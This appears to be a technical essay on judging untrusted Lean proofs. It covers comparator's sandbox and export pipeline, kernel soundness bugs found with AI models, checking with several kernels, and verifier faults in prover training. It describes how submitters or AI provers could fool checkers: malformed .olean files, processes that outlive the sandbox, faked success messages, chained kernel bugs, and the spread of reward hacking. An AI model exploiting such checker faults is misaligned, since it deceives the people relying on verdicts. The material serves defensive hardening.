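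According to the Lean Language Reference, replay catches both deliberate tampering like Limperg's and ordinary bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for example when processing proofs in parallel or loading imports. Honest authors can run into such bugs, so Lean's developers recommend a replay in every project's automatic builds. But lean4checker uses Lean's own kernel, so it will repeat any mistake the kernel made the first time.

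### The trouble with .olean files

A program that loads an .olean file maps it into memory and follows the addresses stored in it without checking that they are valid. This is fast, and it is harmless as long as Lean wrote the file. But if a judge loads a submitter's .olean file, the submitter controls part of the judge's memory.

In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026), Hanson reported that a malformed declaration passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify but not comparator. SafeVerify adapts most of its code from lean4checker, according to its Reservoir page, so a fault that gets past one may well get past the other.

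Henrik Böving, who designed comparator, had expected attacks of this kind and had built comparator to treat the .olean file as malicious input. He was surprised only by how easy this one had been. The Lean kernel assumes that every expression it receives came from Lean's constructors, the functions that create each kind of expression. It relies on this throughout, for instance when it uses values that Lean computed earlier and stored with an expression. Someone who tampers with the data can set those values to anything. Böving compared this to attacks on web browsers, where people go to great lengths to make a program mishandle data they have planted in its memory. He suspected that Lean had been spared only because few people in its community had both the skill and the inclination to attack it.

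GasStationManager, SafeVerify's author, agreed that comparator was safer but thought that the kernel's behaviour was also a bug. Hanson doubted that the developers would want to fix it, since checking every declaration as it enters the kernel might slow Lean down. Böving answered that nobody can expect the kernel to guard every memory address it follows. He described everyday Lean as a fast path for a user who is "kind and well intended", and thought its weaknesses against a hostile user were systemic and probably unfixable. GasStationManager has a point about this fault, but a kernel hardened against it would still read a memory image prepared by a stranger, so a judge should follow Böving.

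Vlad Tsyrklevich wondered who needed this much protection, apart from AI companies worried about a model gaming their checks. He was more concerned about opening other people's code in his editor. Böving mentioned automated competitions that pay out through a blockchain, and admitted that comparator was also "a bit of a marketing thing". People post trick proofs online and claim that Lean is broken, and the developers would rather point to a judge that rejects them than answer each one.

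### comparator, from challenge to verdict

The Lean FRO originally built comparator for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of Kaggle competitions. In *FRO's new verifier*, Rute (2025) asked how it worked, and Böving explained that the judge trusts the challenge file and assumes the solution file is "arbitrarily evil".

The challenge from the previous section, with its definition of `Swapped` and its unproved theorem `swap`, can serve as an example. The judge saves it as `Challenge.lean`. The submitter sends this as `Solution.lean`:

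```lean
def Swapped (p q : Prop) : Prop := q ∧ p

theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : Swapped p q :=
  And.intro h.2 h.1
```

The judge also writes a configuration file.

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["swap"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The last line enables nanoda, a separate kernel. The project's build file must list `Challenge` and `Solution` as two libraries, so that Lean can compile either without the other. According to *Comparator*, comparator then takes these steps:

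1. It compiles `Challenge.lean` in a sandbox. Lean prints its usual warning about `sorry`, which is expected here.
2. In a separate sandboxed process, an export program reads the challenge's .olean file and writes out `swap` and everything it depends on as text.
3. It compiles `Solution.lean` in a sandbox. Any code that the submitter wrote runs now.
4. The export program turns the solution's .olean file into text, again in a sandboxed process of its own.
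5. Outside the sandbox, comparator parses the text and builds every expression afresh. The text contains no memory addresses to follow.
6. It compares the two statements of `swap`, and the definitions they use. Here these are `Swapped` and Lean's "and".
7. It collects the axioms that the solution depends on and compares them with the permitted list. The proof of `swap` uses none.
8. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel, and in nanoda if the judge has turned it on. The kernel works out that `And.intro h.2 h.1` proves "q and p", unfolds `Swapped p q` to the same thing, and accepts.

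The challenge goes through the sandbox and the export only as an extra precaution. In Böving's first description, the judge compiled the challenge and loaded it directly, which is reasonable for a file the judge wrote.

In October 2025, comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a newly announced solution to an Erdős problem, with Mathlib already downloaded in compiled form. Building, exporting and parsing took most of that time. The code that compares statements and checks axioms is 176 lines long without its safeguards. When Rute asked whether comparator re-checked all of Mathlib, Böving answered "Totally", but 20 seconds is far too short for that. Comparator's logs show that it exports only the named theorems and the permitted axioms, so he probably meant that it re-checks every part of Mathlib that the proof uses.

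### Where a bad proof fails

The table lists defects that a solution might have and the point at which comparator would stop them.

| Defect | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| A tactic fails, or the text does not parse | Building the solution |
| Lean drops the theorem without a message, as with DeepSeek's proofs | Export or comparison, because there is no `swap` to find |
| A new instance, notation or definition changes the statement | Comparison of statements |
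| The proof rests on `sorry`, a declared axiom or native evaluation | Axiom check |
| A metaprogram has inserted a false theorem unchecked | Kernel replay |
| The .olean file contains malformed data | Export, parsing or kernel replay |
| The proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel | Only in a second kernel without that bug |
| The challenge does not say what the judge meant | Nowhere |

If the judge adds a native-evaluation axiom to the permitted list, comparator accepts the result on trust, because a replay cannot repeat the calculation.

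The table has no row for a solution that tries to overwrite the challenge or the checker. The sandbox blocks such attempts, but comparator does not check for them. If the build continues and the file also contains a valid proof, comparator correctly accepts the solution as a proof of the theorem. A laboratory that wants to know whether its model is attacking the checker has to monitor for that separately.

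### What the sandbox has to guarantee

The submitter's code can be allowed to do anything inside the sandbox, including writing nonsense into the solution's .olean file, because comparator re-examines everything that comes out. To protect the verdict, the sandbox only has to keep that code away from the challenge, the configuration, the checking programs and the judge's own process. Its second purpose is to protect the rest of the machine.

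Until recently comparator used landrun, which relies on Landlock, a Linux kernel feature for restricting what a process may do. According to the July 2026 documentation, the build can read the whole file system but write only to the project's `.lake` directory, where Lean puts compiled files, and to `/dev`, the directory through which Linux programs reach devices. It has no network access. Böving called these permissions coarse and was uneasy about `/dev`, where writing to a file can have many kinds of effects.

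The compiled challenge is also in `.lake`, so the submitter's code can overwrite it. By then comparator has already exported the challenge, so the change can't affect that run, but it could affect the next run in the same directory. This is a good reason to start each check from a fresh copy, as the benchmark *lean eval* does. The current version of *lean eval* also makes the packages that all problems share read-only inside the sandbox.

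In May 2026 leanprover, the Lean developers' organisation on GitHub, published security notes for that benchmark, which divide an evaluation into 18 steps. Submitted code runs in only one of them, the sandboxed build of the solution. The notes also describe an attack in which a submission starts a background program that outlives the build and replaces the solution's .olean file before the export. When the developers tried this, it failed because the sandbox blocked every program except Lean. They warn that the attack would be possible again if a later version allowed other programs. The submitter would seem to gain nothing from it, though, because they already control the contents of that file and comparator would export and replay the substitute in the same way.

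A sandbox that is silently switched off is a more serious problem. On a Linux kernel without Landlock, landrun ran the program unprotected in the mode comparator used. The developers therefore test the sandbox before every submission with a file that attempts five writes, four of them to forbidden places, and stop if any of the four succeeds. A second test plants fake passwords and access tokens in the environment variables, the settings one program passes to another, and checks that the submitted code cannot read them.

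Neither test covers files. The build can read any file that the user running it can read, including private keys, and a submission could print the contents if submitters can see the build's messages. Böving thought the worst a submission could do was read data in one place and write it elsewhere. That is true of an ordinary desktop, but a service that returns its logs to strangers should keep secrets off the machine.

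A judge can also avoid relying on comparator's sandbox. If the solution was built elsewhere and the finished build is already in the `.lake` directory, comparator does not rebuild it, so the submitter's code never runs on the judge's machine. This amounts to the two-computer arrangement that Niels Voss proposed.

### Separating the judge from the builder

Source filters and other checks that look for known tricks need a new rule for each new trick. Within six hours of Hanson's report, GasStationManager changed SafeVerify to reject his example. The new rules also rejected any file with a `partial` function, which Lean allows without a proof that it finishes. Rute pointed out that people legitimately use such functions when they write tactics, and by that morning GasStationManager had made the ban optional. The comparator tool needed no change because it had never depended on recognising the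 trick.

Böving gave a more general reason for running each stage as its own process. A cleverly corrupted .olean file might take over the export program, but that program can affect the judge only through the text it sends. The judge would still parse that text, compare the statements and replay the proof. If the export ran inside the judge, the same corruption could make the judge print an acceptance.

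The Lean kernel runs inside comparator's own process, which comparator's developers consider safe because the worst a proof could do at that stage is make the kernel wrongly accept it, and a kernel running elsewhere would accept it too. Böving would still have preferred a separate process, but Lean's memory management makes that difficult. He planned to run nanoda in a separate process with even fewer permissions.

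Separation also helps in teaching. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a program for marking homework that used to be vulnerable because it elaborated each submission in the same process that assigned the mark. It now confirms its results with comparator, which rebuilds, exports and replays the relevant declarations.

A script that calls comparator can undo this protection if it searches the output for the success message. comparator's output ends with "Your solution is okay!" when a proof passes, but it also contains messages from the solution's build, and the submitter can put any text in those. The script should use the exit code instead.

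### Changes since Lean 4.29

The Lean 4.29 manual described comparator as using only the official kernel. By version 4.31, in June, the manual also covered nanoda. Also by then, Lean's developers had added "unaligned AI" to the Lean Language Reference's short list of situations that call for comparator.

Packaging has changed the most. Until the summer, a user had to install landrun, which needs the programming language Go and a Linux system, and compile comparator and its export program for the exact version of Lean in use. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, called the landrun requirement "quite onerous". Hanson spent most of a day getting a one-line example to run. Lean could not find his challenge until he declared it as a library, and then the export program could not read the .olean file. He matched the versions of all three programs, but the example ran only after he went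 back to an earlier release of Lean. Kim Morrison responded by publishing matching versions of the tools with each new release.

Lean 4.35 removes most of this work. According to *lean eval*, it includes the `lake comparator` command, the export program, the checker and nanoda, all from the same release. The only extra requirement is bubblewrap, another Linux sandboxing program, which replaces landrun. Bubblewrap depends on user namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 may restrict, in which case the benchmark's installer needs administrator rights to allow them. The benchmark now ignores the settings in older instructions that pointed to separately installed tools.

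A comparator run can also fail when nothing is wrong with the proof. In the Zulip thread *Comparator*, Jason Gross found that a very small project caused a kernel error about a missing basic definition. Böving suspected that the cause was replay code inherited from lean4checker, and thought the error appeared only in such minimal projects. Axiom Math runs comparator as an online service, but according to its documentation, also titled *Comparator*, the service supports only Lean 4.21 and ignores requests for other versions, so a valid proof written for a newer version may fail there.

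### What the judge still has to assume

The judge has to trust the challenge, the files it imports and the project's build settings. This includes any compiled copy of Mathlib that the judge downloads to save time. The replay would catch a false theorem in that copy if the proof used it. An altered definition is more dangerous, because the challenge and the solution would both import it. Their statements would match, but neither would mean what the judge intended.

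comparator's documentation also requires that the judge has never compiled the solution, or anything else hostile, on the same system. Boris Alexeev, who has used AI to solve several Erdős problems, noticed that this ruled him out, since he works on a solution for a long time before it is finished. At the end of 2025 he was checking such proofs by hand or with a script of his own that he called "definitely easily exploitable". Chris Henson suggested deleting the `.lake` directory or starting from a fresh copy of the project.

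Deleting `.lake` removes only compiled files. The requirement exists because code in an earlier build, run without a sandbox, could have edited the challenge or replaced a checking program. A fresh copy from a trusted source fixes an edited challenge, and using a fresh machine also fixes replaced programs. Rute thought such attacks were beyond current AI and almost all Lean users, and recommended comparator even to people who break the rule. That was sensible advice for Alexeev's own proofs, but the assumption about AI was less safe. Seven months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. A laboratory that checks a model's proofs should use a machine on which the model has never run code.

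The sandbox, the operating system and the hardware must all work correctly. The documentation tells users not to run comparator from an administrator's account. Its recommended command also blocked the build from opening Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate, because landrun had a weakness involving these sockets that its users could not fully fix before Linux 7.1.

comparator itself has to be correct. In October 2025 Joseph Myers asked about a solution that comes with its own altered version of Lean's prelude, the file of basic definitions that every other file builds on. Böving conceded that such a change could get through if it touched only a part that the challenge did not use. He thought this unlikely, and expected that a second kernel would catch it. comparator's standing comparison of the kernel's special declarations now limits such changes.

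The check still depends on the logic and the kernels. Exporting to text protects against some kernel bugs, because certain faulty declarations do not survive the translation. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the August release notes in the Lean Language Reference, classifies the newly fixed kernel bugs by whether they affected comparator. Of the five described without qualification as soundness bugs or issues, three did not affect it, and two did unless the user had also turned on another kernel such as nanoda. The sample configuration in comparator's documentation leaves nanoda off, so a judge who copies it checks every proof with one kernel.

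## Kernel bugs and checking with more than one kernel

comparator runs the kernel where a submitter can't reach it, but its verdict is still only as good as the kernel. If the official kernel accepts a false proof in a clean process on a trusted machine, so does comparator. The usual safeguard is a second kernel by a different author, which has to accept the same proof. In the summer of 2026 this safeguard failed twice. In July the second kernel was a week out of date, and in August both kernels missed the same error.

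### nanoda and lean4lean

Lean's official kernel is a C++ program. The best-known alternatives are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote almost entirely in Lean. Both can check exported proofs, so neither has to run a submitter's code.

They differ in how independent they are of the official kernel. Carneiro derived lean4lean directly from the C++ code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page on a public site for testing Lean kernels, says that it therefore likely shares some of the official kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Bailey implemented the same rules with different data structures and a different method of keeping track of variables.

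Another reason Carneiro wrote a kernel in Lean is that people can prove theorems about Lean programs. He reported progress on formalizing Lean's type theory, the set of rules that a kernel enforces, so that he could eventually prove that lean4lean follows them. The paper describes unfinished work, so it doesn't prove that lean4lean has no bugs. It also reports that lean4lean can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

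More recent figures come from the Lean Kernel Arena as of 28 November 2026. The fourth kernel in the table, nano-lean, is newer.

| Kernel | Language | Processor time for Mathlib | Memory | Invalid tests accepted, of 97 | Valid tests rejected, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, Lean 4.35.0 | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB | 0 | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB | 0 | 0 (2 declined) |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB | 0 | 7 |
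| nano-lean | Rust | 63 s | 5.0 GB | 0 | 0 |

The site calculates these times from the number of instructions a kernel executes, so they don't include any speedup from running on several processor cores. In the discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), James Hanson asked why nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official kernel. Bailey answered that nanoda has only one job, which lets him use simpler data structures and memory management. Joachim Breitner, who runs the site, suggested the reason might simply be that Bailey is a great programmer.

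Checking all of Mathlib with both the official kernel and nanoda takes about 50 minutes of processor time. A single proof usually needs only a fraction of Mathlib, so speed is not a reason to skip the second kernel.

### Testing kernels against one another

Breitner opened the arena in January 2026. Each test is an exported proof, and the site runs every kernel on it. By late November the suite contained 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 corner cases with no expected answer. The site ranks kernels first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by how long they take to check Mathlib. A kernel may decline a test that uses a feature it lacks, and the site counts crashes and timeouts as declined tests.

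By February, writing the tests had exposed faults in nanoda and lean4lean, which their developers fixed. Breitner also entered a deliberately simple kernel of his own and offered a drink to anyone who found a flaw in it.

When two kernels disagree, someone has to decide which is right without a complete written specification of Lean. At the launch, nanoda failed one test because it accepted a declaration marked as a theorem whose statement was not a proposition. Hanson doubted that this mattered, since the difference is almost cosmetic at this level. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove anything false, but he wanted the kernels to match because there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel". Bailey added the missing check within the hour.

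This was sensible, but it means that kernel authors change their programs to match the official one, including any mistakes in it that nobody has noticed. The rules do not settle the 30 corner cases, and the official kernel and nanoda give different answers on five of them.

A judge who requires the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean to agree would turn away the seven valid proofs that lean4lean rejects. One of these is a large development named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which the other two kernels accept. lean4lean also checks that Lean's most basic definitions are the ones it expects, so it depends on the version of Lean it was built for. Early in 2026, this check made it decline tests after a routine update.

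According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the site can't tell whether nanoda rejected a proof or failed in some other way, and counts both as a rejection. Some of nanoda's 97 correct answers could therefore be crashes. A judge wouldn't accept the proof in either case, but the result is weaker evidence that nanoda applies the rules correctly.

### Searching for a proof of `False`

A fixed set of tests covers only faults that somebody has thought of. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin instead used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of `False`. The search produced seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

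These numbers are not a reliable way to rank the systems. Stérin acknowledges that experts helped some searches more than others, and a search with better guidance finds more faults. The zero for the official kernel is also weak evidence that it has no faults, because it comes from one attempt by one model. Within five months, people using other models had found several.

The same month, de Moura claimed that independent kernels had caught every bug in Lean's official one. Conversely, the official kernel would presumably have rejected the three false proofs that nanoda and lean4lean accepted in Stérin's results.

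De Moura's claim would be true even if a different kernel had caught each bug. That is reassuring about Lean's kernels as a group, but a judge has to choose which ones to run before anyone knows where the next bug is. A judge who had chosen only one extra kernel could still have missed some of the bugs.

### Two Lean bugs in one week

Two corrective releases of Lean, six days apart, show how much depends on the kind of kernel bug.

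Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed issue 14484, a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug affected opaque definitions, whose values the kernel checks once and never looks into again. The kernel uses temporary variables while it works inside a function, and a finished definition should not contain any. The kernel enforced this rule for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque definitions. Exploiting the gap required running code in the same process as the kernel. A definition with this defect does not survive export to text, so comparator was safe, according to the Lean Language Reference.

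Three days later Ramana Kumar published his "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry` and depended on no axioms. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. According to de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers posted a fix an hour after the report, Breitner reviewed it, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

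This fault was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a type of data that its author defines by listing the ways to build a value. It is nested if a value can contain, say, a list of values of the same type, as in this tree:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree here is a node with a list of smaller trees below it. To work out the induction rule for trees, the kernel makes an auxiliary type, a private version of "list of trees". For some unusual types, the kernel left out part of the author's declaration at this step because the auxiliary type didn't need it. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but never checked the omitted part, so an author could put something invalid there.

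The metaprogram that got the declaration past the elaborator had to run only once. The result was an ordinary declaration that any copy of the official kernel would accept.

| | Issue 14484 | Issue 14576 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted proof exposed it, and Kiran Gopinathan isolated it |
| Kind of fault | No check for temporary variables in opaque definitions | No check of part of a nested type |
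| Hostile code in the kernel's own process | Always necessary | Necessary only to create the declaration |
| Survives export to text | No | Yes |
| comparator with the official kernel alone | Safe | Fooled |
| Fix | Lean 4.32.1, 22 July | Lean 4.32.2, 28 July |

The second fault defeated every check that relied on the official kernel. Brossard built a separate example, a proof of 0 = 1, on Lean 4.31.0. Its axiom list was empty, and `leanchecker` also accepted it.

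Brossard's advisory is less reliable about versions. It names 4.31.0 as the last affected release and says that no stable release contained the fix. But 4.32.2, which did contain it, had been out for five days when he sent the advisory on 2 August. Versions 4.32.0 and 4.32.1 must also have been vulnerable, since both came out before the fix. A Lean 4.32.1 user who relied on the advisory could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

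De Moura called this an implementation bug and said that Lean's underlying theory has no such hole. The remedy is therefore to fix the program, because a correct one would have rejected the proof under the existing rules.

### How one proof passed two kernels

lean4lean had the same fault, because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. nanoda did not, and checked the part that the official kernel ignored. The Collatz proof still passed a copy of nanoda that was a week old, because that copy had a different fault.

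The fault in nanoda concerned projections, which extract one component of a structure, as `h.2` does in the proof of `swap`. Each projection includes the name of the type it takes apart, and nanoda did not check that the name was right. Jeremy Chen reported the fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report on the official kernel.

The two faults combined because of the kinds and locations of the errors they let through. A kernel accepts an invalid proof if it misses the error in it.

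| Where the error is | Wrong type name in a projection | Any other kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| In the part that the official kernel ignored | Both accept | Only the official kernel accepts |
| Anywhere else | Only the old nanoda accepts | Both reject |

The official kernel missed every kind of error in one place, which is a whole row of the table. The old nanoda missed one kind of error in every place, which is a whole column. A row and a column always cross, and the Collatz proof has its error where these two do. If each kernel had missed only one kind of error in one place, the two faults would probably not have overlapped. The Lean Language Reference likewise says that the nature of the Lean bug allowed a proof to exploit unrelated bugs in another checker as well.

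The security company VulnCheck published an official vulnerability record for the bug, CVE-2026-72844, on 20 August. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) contradicts de Moura's account by saying that the official kernel did not check the type names in projections either, as does Brossard's advisory. If they are right, the two kernels shared a fault, and the Collatz case would be stronger evidence against their independence than de Moura's account suggests. His account is more likely to be right, because his team wrote the fix, which makes the official kernel check the part it had ignored when it accepted the bad projection.

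Nobody knows whether the timing was a coincidence. Kumar thought it was but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, then publishing a fault in one kernel can help an attacker against anyone who has not updated. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs, so several turned up at once. If he is right, more discoveries should follow. Brossard quotes De Moura as writing "This is going to keep happening"; De Moura's reason was that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

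### A fault that two kernels shared

The developers spent the following weeks looking for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, including the fixes for both July bugs. Several are hardening, meaning extra checks that close no known hole. One of these makes the kernel compare the type names of projections, a check that nanoda had lacked.

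The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes two further soundness bugs in the kernel's logic, both of which OpenAI's internal models helped exploit. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one of them. Whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent then produced two distinct exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

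The other bug is the most serious evidence against relying on a pair of kernels. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a kernel must determine whether something is a proposition before allowing data to be extracted from it. The official kernel's test for this gave the wrong answer on certain unusual expressions, which made it possible to prove `False`. The false proof also passed nanoda, so one error was enough to get past both kernels. Keeping nanoda up to date would not have helped until someone found the fault. The developers believed that lean4lean did not have this bug.

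The first repair also missed a copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the official kernel's source, which needed a second fix.

Two more problems in the same release were outside the logic. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could make one of the counters in Lean's runtime overflow, which corrupted memory and could lead to a proof of `False`. The official portable Linux version used an old release of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and bugs in that library could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases. The developers moved to GMP 6.3.0 and made the kernel refuse numbers above a size limit, 128 MB by default, to keep the arithmetic in a range that people use often.

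This table shows which of the three kernels had each of the summer's faults, leaving out the one in GMP and those that did not affect comparator.

| Fault | Release with the fix | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring part of a nested type (14576) | 28 July | Had it | Free of it, though older copies had the projection fault | Had it |
| Missing some propositions because of how their universe level was written | 10 August | Had it | Free of it | Not reported |
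| Wrong test for propositions on unusual expressions | 21 August | Had it | Accepted the false proof | Probably free of it |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | 21 August | Had it | Free of it | Not reported |
| Memory corruption from a counter | 21 August | Had it | Free of it | Probably had it, as it runs on the same runtime |

De Moura's March claim holds, but narrowly. For every fault in the table, at least one of the two other kernels would have rejected the false proof, provided that nanoda was up to date and the developers were right about lean4lean. But adding only nanoda to the official kernel would have failed in August, and adding only lean4lean would have failed in July.

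Lean's less independent kernel was the one without the August fault. A kernel that shares code with the official one is more likely to have the same bugs, but programmers who write separate code can still make the same mistake, especially when the only full description of the rules is one program's code.

### Accident and search

The case for a second kernel often rests on an implicit calculation. Suppose each kernel misses an error in one honest proof in a million, and the two kernels' failures are unrelated. Both will then accept the same bad proof about once in a trillion proofs. Nobody knows the real rates, but the second kernel clearly adds a lot of protection.

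The calculation still works reasonably well if the failures are related. If the second kernel misses one in ten of the errors that the first misses, the pair misses a tenth as many errors as the first kernel alone. An honest author doesn't know which errors both kernels miss and has no reason to make those in particular.

Checking with two kernels protects against someone looking for a false proof only if no false proof passes both. How often ordinary proofs trigger an error in either kernel doesn't matter, because the searcher isn't picking proofs at random. The source code of both kernels is public, so the searcher can study each for gaps and then try to combine them. Even an overlap of one in ten errors is more than enough for an attack.

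Every statement follows from `False`, so a single proof of `False` that both kernels accept lets whoever has it "prove" any theorem until someone finds the fault. An accidental error would normally affect only the theorem in which it occurred.

A second kernel still makes it harder to get a false proof accepted. After the Collatz case, de Moura argued that checking with an independent kernel "still works", since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. The second kernel would have stopped that proof in July if the judge had updated nanoda. But his argument was about one attack, and in August a single bug was enough.

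The arena offers some evidence that kernels' mistakes overlap. In late November, nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances. These fall on only 14 of the 97 invalid tests, fewer than we would expect if the mistakes were unrelated, and six entries failed the same test. Sixteen of the 29 come from five tests whose names refer to nested types, the feature that caused the Collatz bug.

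This clustering is partly an artefact, because some entries are versions of the same program and the test authors deliberately chose difficult cases. But it fits the summer's events. The mistakes are concentrated where the rules are hardest to implement, and a searcher would look there first.

### More kernels

When they fixed the Collatz bug, Lean's developers promised to invest in more hardening, more testing and more independent kernels. The arena had five kernels in February and 36 entries by late November, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Twelve entries check Mathlib in less than half the official kernel's time without accepting any invalid test, so they are fast enough to add to a routine check.

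The number of kernels is a poor measure of how independent they are. Several entries share a code base, the names of others suggest that they started from nanoda, and all of them are run against the same tests. Writing a kernel in a different programming language protects against one class of faults, as nanoda's immunity to the counter bug showed, but not against programmers misunderstanding a rule in the same way.

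A judge who runs several kernels also needs a rule for disagreements. A majority vote would have been a poor one in 2026. The official kernel and lean4lean would presumably have outvoted an up-to-date nanoda on a proof that exploited the July bug, and in August the official kernel and nanoda would have outvoted lean4lean. The lone kernel was right both times. The safer rule is to reject a proof if any kernel rejects it, and to have a person investigate. This sometimes delays a valid proof, as with the seven that lean4lean rejects, but a delay is easier to recover from than accepting a false theorem.

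### Verified kernels and smaller ones

A verified kernel comes with a proof that the program follows the formal rules of the logic. The summer's most important faults, the Collatz bug and the shared August bug, were both places where a program departed from those rules, and a complete proof of correctness would have failed there. Verification also covers proofs that nobody has tried yet, so it does not depend on luck the way checking with a second kernel does.

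Such a proof shows only that the program is correct as Lean defines it, while the judge runs compiled code. The counter overflow and the errors in GMP occurred below the level that the proof covers, and a kernel verified in Lean and then compiled with Lean would run on the same runtime. The proof also cannot show from Lean's own axioms that the rules are free of contradiction, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so it has to assume this or use stronger axioms.

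A kernel must also check the proof that a verified kernel is correct. This is less circular in practice than it sounds, because honest proof writers are unlikely to hit a kernel bug by accident, and several kernels can check their work. The argument is weaker if a trained model writes the proof, since the model may again be searching for anything the kernel accepts, including a proof that exploits a bug. Lean now ships with verified kernels, so a judge can use them alongside the other protections.

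Another reply is that the kernel does too much. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post prompted by the Collatz case, acknowledges that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle and many other systems. The question in its title is fair, because Lean's kernel itself generates the rules for reasoning about complicated declarations such as nested types. If code outside the kernel translated such types into simpler ones and the kernel checked the result, a mistake in the translation would lead to a rejected proof.

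The list of fixes supports him in part. Four of the twelve kernel changes in Lean 4.33.0 concern inductive types, and so do several in 4.33.1. One of these changes is a step toward what he suggests. The kernel used to install the rules it generated for an inductive type without checking them again. Now it checks them like anything else, so an error in the generating code should lead to a rejection.

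But the shared August bug was in the test for whether something is a proposition, which even a very small kernel for this logic would need. The bug in comparisons came from reusing earlier answers, which a kernel could avoid by running more slowly. A smaller kernel would have fewer places for such mistakes and be easier to verify, but switching to one would be a large change to a system on which millions of lines already depend.

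### Keeping every kernel up to date

The practical lesson the developers drew from July was to upgrade both kernels. Updating takes little effort and would have stopped the Collatz proof. Earlier results also need another check with the repaired kernel, because their proofs might have exploited a fault in the old one that nobody knew about. A replay makes this fairly easy.

Updating can't help with a bug that nobody has reported, and fixes take time to reach people. Projects usually stay on one version of Lean for months, and their version of nanoda may be just as old. Lean 4.35 includes a compatible copy of nanoda, but anyone who relies on that copy gets nanoda's fixes only with the next Lean release. The nanoda bug in the Collatz case was fixed only a few days before the proof appeared. It is safest for a judge with a valuable result to download the current version of each kernel just before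 the check.

That advice carries its own risk, because every update could install a tampered program. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, reacting to the news that someone was now tracking nanoda daily, expected AI systems to attack the distribution of proof checkers much more often than they exploit soundness bugs, but offered no evidence. A judge can reduce the risk by building each kernel from source code at a recorded version and keeping it on a machine that has never run a submitted file. Running the arena's 97 invalid proofs through each new copy before trusting it also helps, since a kernel that accepts everything would fail immediately.

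## Using the checker's verdict as a training reward

Someone checking one valuable proof can spend an hour on it, with a clean machine and two up-to-date kernels, but a laboratory training a prover may need a thousand verdicts every fifteen minutes. Because the prover learns from each verdict, accepting an invalid proof makes it more likely to write that kind of proof again, whereas a journal that accepts one has a single wrong paper.

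### How a prover learns from verdicts

Laboratories use two main methods, often together. In expert iteration, the prover attempts many problems, the laboratory keeps the proofs that Lean accepts, and the prover trains on them as model answers before the next round. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the prover after every batch so that accepted attempts become more likely.

A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight passes, it earns a reward of 1 against a group average of 1/8, and training pushes the prover towards whatever that attempt did. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the prover learns nothing from that problem. So a false acceptance has the most influence on problems the prover can't solve, because every genuine attempt fails and the falsely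 accepted one is the only one to score above average.

With expert iteration, an invalid proof also enters a dataset that other laboratories may reuse. Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues (2025) took the test proofs for *Kimina Lean Server* from NuminaMath-LEAN, a public collection, and removed 26 that were marked complete but contained `sorry`.

### Starting from 1 per cent

A small calculation shows how quickly a rare false acceptance can spread. Suppose a prover works on 1,000 problems. An honest attempt succeeds half the time on 400 of them and never on the other 600, so 20% of honest attempts pass. The checker also has a fault, and attempts that exploit it pass 80% of the time on any problem. At first the prover exploits the fault about once in 400 attempts, so 1% of the accepted proofs are invalid. After each round the laboratory retrains the prover on all the accepted proofs, and the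 share of its attempts that exploit the fault then matches the share of those proofs that did.

| Round | Attempts using the fault | Attempts accepted | Attempts with a valid proof | Accepted proofs that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 20.2% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 22.3% | 19.2% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 28.3% | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 39.3% | 43.6% | 12.1% | 72.1% |
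| 6 | 72.1% | 63.3% | 5.6% | 91.2% |

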